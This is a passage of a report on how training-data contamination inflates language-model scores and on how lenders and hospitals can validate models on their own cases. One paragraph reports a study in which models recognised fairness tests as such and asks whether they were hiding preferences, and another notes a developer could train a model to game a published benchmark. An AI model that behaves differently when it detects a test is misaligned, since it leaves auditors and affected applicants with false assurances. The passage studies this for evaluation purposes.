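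Lazem and Teahan (2026), in *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?*, studied a similar handover, from a compressed model to its full-size version. The models decided whether to accept or reject information extracted from patients' case histories. The researchers used 1,250 decisions to set a confidence threshold and another 1,250 to test it. They wanted the two versions to disagree on at most 5% of the decisions the compressed model kept, and they met that target overall. But for one medical model, OpenBioLLM-70B, the versions disagreed on 17.4% of rejections. When the researchers set separate thresholds for accepting and rejecting, the compressed version of this model had to hand over every rejection because there were too few to set a reliable threshold.

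Agreement between the two versions doesn't mean either is right. The case histories also come from a public collection, PMC-Patients, so the models may have trained on some of them. If that training made the compressed model more reliable at a given confidence level, the threshold would be too lenient for a hospital's own patients.

A doctor who reviews the case may still miss the error. Liu, Ding and colleagues cite work by Qazi and colleagues in which physicians who saw wrong answers from a language model often missed the mistakes and became less accurate in their own diagnoses.

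### Fairness audits on familiar data

A fairness audit checks whether a model treats groups differently. A common measure, equal opportunity, compares the model's approval rates across groups among people who would repay. Suppose that, among new applicants who would repay, a model approves 80% of men and 60% of women, a gap of 20 points. If it has memorized half of the test records in each group and gets those right, the measured rates become 90% and 80%, and the gap shrinks to 10 points. In general, memorizing a share c of the records in both groups multiplies the gap by 1 − c. If the model had memorized every test record, the audit would show no gap even if the model treated new applicants unequally.

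Recall affects other measures differently. Statistical parity compares groups' approval rates, regardless of who would repay. A model that recalled every outcome would reproduce any gap between groups in the old records, so its statistical parity score could get better or worse. Recalling more of one group's records than the other's could also create a gap in equal opportunity.

Researchers audit language models on the same few public tables. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) used the Adult census table and COMPAS, which records whether American defendants reoffended. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) used a version of German Credit to look for gender bias.

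Liu, Gautam and colleagues (2023) audited GPT-3.5 on Adult, German Credit and COMPAS in *Confronting LLMs with Traditional ML*, but didn't check whether the model had seen these datasets in training. They suggest that such models have had limited exposure to tables, which is doubtful for these three. On Adult, GPT-3.5 had an equal-opportunity gap of 48 points between men and women, so any memorization clearly didn't hide the bias. On German Credit the gap was close to zero, but only because the model called almost every applicant a good risk, with an accuracy of about 50%.

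*Improving LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via In-Context Learning* (Cherepanova, Lee and colleagues, 2024) also doesn't list exposure among its limitations, but its results allow a rough check. The researchers tested the same models on Adult, from 1994, and on ACS Income, a similar task with 2018 data. The table shows how equal men's and women's error rates were before the researchers tried to make the language models fairer (1 means equal).

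| Model | Adult | ACS Income |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.43 | 0.89 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0.57 | 0.94 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 0.67 | 0.88 |

The language models all scored lower for fairness on Adult, the older table, whereas they should have scored higher if recall had made them look fair. CatBoost, which had seen only 50 training rows and had a fairness constraint, also scored lower on Adult, so the tables themselves differ. The comparison gives no sign of a false pass, but it can't rule out that exposure hid part of the unfairness on Adult.

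In *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the language models may have been trained on the Adult, COMPAS and Taiwanese credit-card datasets. They argue that this would have favoured those models, which were still mostly less accurate and less fair than conventional methods. This argument supports their ranking, but it wouldn't help a lender who wants to know whether a model that passed such a test is fair.

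They also found that the make-up of the test set can hide unfairness. Earlier studies often used test sets in which men and women were equally likely to have high incomes, so a perfectly accurate model would select both equally often. With the natural mix of people in Adult, the average gap in selection rates rose from 7 to 16 points for sex and from 6 to 12 for race. The equal-opportunity gap rose for race but hardly changed for sex.

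Checking whether a model has been exposed to a dataset isn't difficult. *Do You Really Need Public Data?* (2025), a study of privacy methods, tested whether three language models could recite rows from its census and other tables, and none could. But all three could name the census dataset from its first few rows, and Silvestri and colleagues warn that recitation tests miss weaker familiarity.

A model can also recognise a fairness test without having seen the cases before. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) gave five models job, loan or emergency-care applications that were identical except for names suggesting different races. The models ranked all the applicants equal and, when asked the purpose of the request, described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. But they did the same when the applicants differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the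 ties don't prove that the models were hiding a preference.

When the researchers disguised the test by varying the applicants' qualifications, the models mentioned fairness only 2% of the time. The researchers found no statistically significant racial differences after correcting for the number of comparisons. But the lending version of the ranking test could have missed a penalty about twice as large as the biggest one reported in the study that prompted this work.

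### Would local validation catch the error first?

A careful hospital or lender would test the model on its own cases before relying on it, which would often reveal an inflated score. Such a test can also catch problems unrelated to contamination. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Machine Learning for Type 2 Diabetes Risk Prediction* (2026) took a conventional model built on one American health survey and tested it on people from another. The model overstated the risk of the highest-risk tenth by 10 to 15 percentage points. At cutoffs above 18%, using it would have been worse than screening nobody.

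Local validation works well if outcomes arrive quickly and there are enough of them. The hospital in the example would need about 86 ill patients to have an 80% chance of detecting that the model catches 80% of cases rather than 90%. That means testing about 1,700 patients, which takes less than nine weeks at 200 a week. The hospital would notice the extra false alarms sooner. Among the first 200 flagged patients, it would expect 64 to be ill but find about 35. But it can count missed cases only if it also tests patients the model cleared. For a disease that affects one person in 1,000, it would have to test about 86,000 patients.

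The lender needs only about 1,100 approved loans to distinguish a default rate of 5.7% from one of 4.0%, but it has to wait for the borrowers to repay or default. Suppose it makes 7,000 three-year loans a year and relies on the model in the meantime. By the time the first loans end, it will have approved about 21,000, with 360 more defaults than planned and $2.3 million less profit. Missed payments would give some earlier warning. But the lender will never see that some of the people it refused would have repaid. Its data on older loans has a similar gap, because it includes only people whom the lender's previous method approved.

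Fairness is harder to check locally because the groups can be small. Suppose the model catches 80% of ill patients in most of the population but 70% in a group that makes up a tenth of it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the hospital would need about 180 ill patients from the smaller group. If 5% of patients are ill, it would have to test about 36,000 people to find that many. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) proposes that several auditors pool their results, since a single auditor will struggle to collect enough cases representative of the people a model serves.

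## How should a language model be tested before a lender or hospital relies on it?

A lender or hospital learns most from testing a model on its own recent cases, because their outcomes can't have been in the model's training data. But collecting enough cases takes time, and sending them to an outside model can spoil them for later tests. Researchers have therefore proposed ways to repair public benchmarks or correct their scores. These methods can help an institution choose which models to test on its own cases.

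### Private cases

Most loan files and hospital records have never been on the web, so a developer is unlikely to have trained on them. They also describe the people the institution serves. Before the records can be used for testing, someone has to confirm the outcomes, remove identifying details and get permission to use them. A small lender may also have too few defaults to learn much from the test.

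Test cases are no longer fully private once the institution sends them to a hosted model. Al-Lawati and colleagues warn in their paper on contamination-resistant benchmarks that testing through a provider's interface risks exposing the dataset. If the provider keeps the prompts and trains on them, the test cases may be in the next version's training data.

The danger is smaller if the prompts leave out the outcomes. In *CoreEval*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned eight open models on the text of five test sets without the answers. Scores hardly changed on four of the tests and mostly fell on the fifth. But a bank reveals outcomes if it includes solved cases in the prompt as examples, and a hospital note may state the diagnosis.

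An institution that runs an open-weight model on its own computers doesn't have to send its test cases to a provider. If it uses a hosted model, it can sign a contract that forbids the provider to store the prompts or train on them, but it can't easily check that the provider complies. The safest course is to avoid testing again with any case it has already sent, and to keep other cases back for the next test.

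Several hospitals could also share a private test through a trusted third party. Al-Lawati and colleagues describe a system, TRUCE, in which either the test's owner runs the model or both sides load their material into a secure computing environment. But developers of commercial models rarely hand over their parameters, and outsiders can't check the questions for mistakes.

### Rewriting and refreshing public tests

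*CoreEval* is mainly a method for updating old test questions. A language model picks out the people, places and organisations in a text, and a program looks up recent news about them in GDELT, a database of world events. The model then rewrites the text around the new facts while trying to keep the original answer. The facts and the answer are then checked, and the text is rewritten again if either is wrong.

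To see whether this works, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on ordinary training examples, with and without the test questions and answers. Adding the test raised scores by an average of 7.6 points on the original questions, 2.0 points on versions with only the wording changed, and 1.0 point on the updated versions. (The scores are F1 scores averaged over the possible answers.) New wording therefore removed most of the advantage, and new facts removed more.

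The rewriting also introduces errors. Five researchers checked a sample and found that between 94% and 97% of the answers were right, depending on the task. If 5% of a benchmark's answers are wrong, a gap of a point or two between two models' scores is weak evidence that one is better.

All five tasks were text classification, such as deciding whether a tweet is ironic, where the answer follows from the text. A loan application doesn't determine whether the borrower will default, so if a program doubles the income on it, nobody knows whether this imaginary borrower would have repaid. The method therefore can't produce new test cases for credit scoring, or for predicting how a patient will fare. It suits diagnostic questions better, since a doctor can check the new answer. But checking takes work, and the clinician in Bedi and colleagues' study rejected about a third of the altered questions.

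Evaluators can instead write questions from new material, as LiveMedBench's team does every week. Al-Lawati and colleagues point out that these questions soon enter training data too, and that a changing test makes progress hard to track. A hospital can still measure progress by running the old and new models on the same edition of the test.

### Publishing a test without its text

Al-Lawati and colleagues propose publishing benchmarks in a form that models can answer but can't easily learn from. When a model reads a question, it computes sets of numbers, called keys and values, for each token. It can then write the answer using these numbers, without the question's words. Ordinary training requires the words, because the model learns by predicting them. The benchmark's makers would therefore publish the keys and values, another set of numbers for the last token, and the correct answer, but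 not the question.

Stored keys and values only work with the model that produced them. To test another model, an evaluator would have to translate them using both models' parameters, so a bank couldn't do this with a closed model unless its developer helped. The files are also large, at about 50 gigabytes per 100,000 tokens for Llama 2 7B, though heavy compression can reduce this to about 350 megabytes.

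Attackers can sometimes reconstruct the text from the numbers, especially with older model designs, which would be a serious problem if the questions came from patient records. A developer seeking a higher score could probably also train a model to give the published answers when it receives the published numbers. The scheme would mainly prevent accidental contamination, and Al-Lawati and colleagues haven't yet tested it as a whole.

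### Estimating the inflation and subtracting it

Developers could also make it possible to correct a contaminated score. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* proposes that they add a few test questions to the training data and record which ones. They can then measure how much more familiar the finished model is with these questions than with ones they held back. This lets them convert the model's familiarity with any other question into a probability that the question was in the training data.

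The simplest correction gives each question a weight proportional to 1 − p, where p is that probability. A question with p = 0.9 then counts a tenth as much as one that is certainly new. A second correction also uses q, the estimated chance that the model would have answered correctly without exposure. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, each question contributes

pq + (1 − p)y

to the corrected score. Suppose the model gets a question right, but p is 0.9 and q is 0.4. The question then counts as 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.46 of a right answer.

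The researchers tried this on pairs of 8-billion-parameter models from the Hubble project, which Wei and colleagues also used in the planting experiments described earlier. One model in each pair had trained on test questions and the other had not, so the second model's score showed what the first model's should have been. The table gives the typical error, in points, on simulated tests of 500 MMLU questions, 30% of which had leaked.

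| Leaked questions | No correction | Weighting only | Both estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 1 copy | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Random, 16 copies | 6.4 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| Random, 64 or 256 copies | 13.1 | 6.4 | 1.8 |
| Easy, 64 or 256 copies | 0.5 | 7.5 | 11.2 |
| Medium, 64 or 256 copies | 10.3 | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| Hard, 64 or 256 copies | 29.2 | 22.3 | 15.4 |

The correction works well when leaked questions are no easier or harder than the rest. When they are easy, the model would have answered most of them correctly anyway, so correcting the score makes it much less accurate. This could happen often if widely copied questions tend to be easy. When the leaked questions are hard, even the better of these two corrections leaves an error of 15 points.

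Ten planted questions were enough to calibrate the weights in the heavily contaminated tests, although estimating q took several hundred. Planted Wikipedia passages worked nearly as well as planted MMLU questions, with an error of 5.5 points compared with 4.7 when the researchers used only the weights. A developer might therefore plant one set of passages and use it to correct many benchmarks, but nobody has tried this with loan tables or patient records.

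The experiment covers only exact copies. It also treats any improvement on questions that did not leak as genuine ability, so gains like those Spiesberger and colleagues found on unseen questions would stay in the corrected score. Above all, it needs the developer's help, because a hospital can't add questions to the training data of a model that has already been trained. The hospital could, however, ask the developer for a list of planted items and access to token probabilities.

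### Suppressing memory in a finished model

Other methods interfere with a contaminated model while it writes its answers. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (Hou, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a method can produce the right average score without restoring the model's original performance on individual questions.

Researchers trained Llama 2 7B on 660 of the 1,319 school mathematics questions in the GSM8K test and kept a clean version of the model for comparison. The contaminated model's accuracy was 32 points higher. An earlier method called LNE-blocking, which estimates how contaminated each question is and disrupts the model's answers accordingly, cut the gap to about 2 points.

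The researchers had each model answer every question 50 times so they could compare results on individual questions. For example, if the clean model solves each of two questions half the time, and the treated model always solves one and never solves the other, both average 50%, but the treated model is 50 points off on each question. With LNE-blocking, the average difference per question was 19 points, compared with 38 points without treatment. The method suppressed too much on some questions and too little on others, and these errors largely cancelled out in the overall average.

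Hou and colleagues prefer a measure that groups questions by how often the clean model solves them and gives every group equal weight. By that measure, LNE-blocking barely helped, reducing the difference from 33 points to 29. Their own method, RailCap, reduced it to 19. RailCap detects when the model is returning to its single most likely answer and makes the next word of that answer no more probable than the second most likely word.

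If a bank only wants to know a model's average accuracy on this test, an error of 2 points may be good enough. But the bank can't assume that the errors will also cancel out on another test or within each group of borrowers. To check, it would need an uncontaminated version of the same model, which it could simply test instead. By the grouped measure, LNE-blocking also did worse than no treatment on all three models in the study when the leaked questions were paraphrases.

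### Silent running

In silent running, the model receives real cases as they arrive, but staff make their decisions without seeing its answers. The institution later compares the model's answers with the outcomes. This guards against input leakage, because no input field can contain an outcome that hasn't happened yet. Silent running also exposes practical faults, such as laboratory results that reach the model hours late.

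A hospital still has to find out what happened to the patients the model cleared. In the earlier invented example, the model flagged 2,300 of 10,000 patients and missed 100 of the 500 who were ill. If the hospital tested everyone the model flagged and a random 1,000 of the 7,700 it cleared, it would expect to find about 13 missed cases. It would then estimate about 100 missed cases among all 7,700, but the true number could plausibly be between about 50 and 170.

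The hospital also has to decide beforehand what to do if the model detects a dangerous condition the doctors missed. It could show the model's answer to a second doctor after the first has recorded a decision, which protects the patient and still allows a fair comparison.

A lender can run a model silently at little cost, but it won't learn whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. To find out, it could approve a few of them at random. In the earlier example, 400 of the 3,000 people the model would refuse would default, so the lender would lose an average of about $450 on each loan to this group. Approving 200 of them would cost about $91,000 and let the lender estimate the group's default rate to within about 5 percentage points. Defaulting also harms borrowers, so the lender should keep these loans small.

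### Randomised trials

A randomised trial can show what happens when doctors use a model's answers. Running the model silently, with its answers hidden from staff, can't show this, because a doctor may ignore a correct warning or trust a wrong one. In the trial, the hospital randomly assigns some patients or wards to care with the model and others to care without it, then compares the results. Because the trial measures what happens to new patients, memorised exam questions can't inflate its findings.

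A trial that compares diagnosis with and without the model must be large. Suppose doctors miss 20% of ill patients without the model and 15% with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, the trial would need about 900 ill patients in each group. If 5% of patients are ill, it would need about 36,000 patients in total. It would need even more if it assigned whole wards rather than individual patients to each group, because patients on the same ward tend to have similar results.

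A lender could randomly assign applicants to its current method or to the model. To distinguish a default rate of 4.0% from one of 5.7%, it would need about 2,500 approved loans in each group and enough time for borrowers to repay or default. It should also compare how many people each method approves, since a lender can cut defaults by refusing more applicants.

A trial makes sense when the model would change important decisions and has already done well in silent running. Running a trial for every software update is hard to justify, so institutions also need a quicker procedure they can repeat.

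### A procedure for one lender and one hospital

Suppose a lender wants to use a hosted language model to rank applicants for three-year personal loans, and a hospital wants one to choose which patients to scan. Before testing, both should write down the decision the model would inform, the method they use now, and the result that would justify a change. If they choose that result after seeing the scores, they may be tempted to pick one the model has already achieved.

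1. Check when each input was recorded. The lender rebuilds every application as it stood on the day of the decision, without later balances, collection notes or changes to the interest rate. The hospital removes discharge codes and any treatment that doctors started because they already suspected the disease. Both then try to predict the outcome from each field alone. A field that does surprisingly well needs an explanation.

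2. Probe for exposure. If a public test helped to put the model on the shortlist, the institution runs the completion checks described earlier on that test and on newly written items. If the model can recite only the public test, the institution disregards the public score. A clean result doesn't clear the score.

3. Compare original and altered cases. The lender changes an income of $48,210 to $48,300 and renames the columns. The hospital rewords case histories, and a doctor confirms that the diagnosis still holds. Suppose the model gets 400 of 500 original cases right and 385 of the altered ones, because 35 answers went from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right. The fall is 3 points, with a 95% interval from about 0 to 6. A clear fall is a warning sign, but a model that has learned the answers may also do well on the altered cases.

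4. Run simple baselines on the same cases. The lender fits a logistic regression and boosted trees to its older loans, and also tests its present scorecard. The hospital does the same with its records and includes its doctors' own decisions. Both include the rule that always names the commonest outcome. If the language model can't beat the logistic regression, there is little reason to go on.

5. Test the model on local cases whose outcomes became known after its training cutoff, ideally through silent running. The hospital in the earlier example needs about nine weeks for this. The lender has to wait much longer, and until it has results, it keeps its present method in charge.

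6. Report calibration and results for subgroups, with intervals. Suppose the hospital looks at the 170 patients with the highest predicted risks. The model gave them an average risk of 32%, but only 29 of them (17%) were ill. The interval runs from about 11% to 23%, so the model was clearly overconfident about these patients. Suppose it also caught 7 of the 9 ill patients in a minority group. That is 78%, but the interval runs from 40% to 97%, so the hospital can't yet tell whether the model works as well for this group as for others.

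7. Repeat the test when the model, the prompt or the input data change. The institution uses cases it has never sent to the provider, and runs the old and new versions on the same ones if both are still available. The hospital can collect another batch in nine weeks. The lender gets new outcomes slowly, so it should hold back perhaps a third of its recent loans for this purpose from the start.

An institution with few cases should use them for steps 4 and 5. Once it has tested the model on enough new local cases, it can base its decision on those results, whether good or bad, and contamination of a public benchmark no longer matters much.

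### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, but most of the requirements for these systems don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new date for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, as 2 August 2028, and explains that lawmakers wanted companies to have technical standards and guidance before they had to comply. Until then, medical software still has to meet the EU's existing rules on medical devices.

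Once it applies, Article 10 of the Act will require developers of high-risk systems to use test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. The Act defines test data as data for an independent evaluation. This implies that developers should keep them separate from the training data, but Article 10 doesn't set out a check for overlap with all the data used to train an underlying language model.

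Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. A summary might help by showing that a developer collected data from a particular site, though not whether the data included a particular loan table. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says that the amendment widens the legal grounds for processing personal data to detect bias, which could make it easier for a lender to test its model on different groups.

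### American bank supervisors

The main American guidance on testing bank models, the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, excludes generative AI, including language models, in a footnote. The Federal Reserve issued it with two other agencies in April 2026. For the models it covers, it recommends testing on cases outside the development data and from other periods. It also advises banks that buy a model to understand its development data and compare its outputs with real outcomes. It doesn't discuss public benchmarks or how to check whether a bought model's development data overlaps with the test cases. The guidance isn't enforceable and is aimed mostly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

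One of the other two agencies was the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin accompanying the guidance, withdrew the agency's 1997 advice on examining credit-scoring models and announced plans to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI.

In November, the OCC (2026) published a separate framework for its examiners that does cover generative AI in credit decisions. It calls the technology "super intelligence", following an executive order. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the framework creates no new requirements. Examiners may consider the quality of a bank's data, where the data came from and how well they represent customers. They may also expect more rigorous testing of models that matter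 more. An examiner checking where data came from could reasonably ask about overlap, but a bank can trace only its own data, not the developer's.

State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that in September the agencies' umbrella group published its own list of questions, documents and risk levels for examiners.

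### Medical devices and research reports

In the United States, medical guidance addresses overlap between training and test data more directly than banking guidance does. In 2021, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Canadian and British regulators published principles for machine learning in medical devices. Under one principle, training and test data should be independent, and developers should consider whether the two share patients, hospitals or ways of collecting data. The principles aren't binding, and some clinical software that only supports a doctor's judgement falls outside the FDA's device rules.

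A company that builds a medical device on a closed language model can separate the patients it uses for fine-tuning from those it uses for testing, but it can't rule out that the original developer trained on some of the test patients' records. The most convincing evidence would come from testing the device on new patients from hospitals that have never released their records.

TRIPOD-LLM, a 2025 extension of the TRIPOD reporting guidelines, asks researchers who publish studies of language models to give the dates of the oldest and newest text in both the development data and the test data. If all the test cases are newer than the training data, the model couldn't have trained on them. If they are older, overlap was possible, and readers would need the results of a search or an exposure test to learn more.
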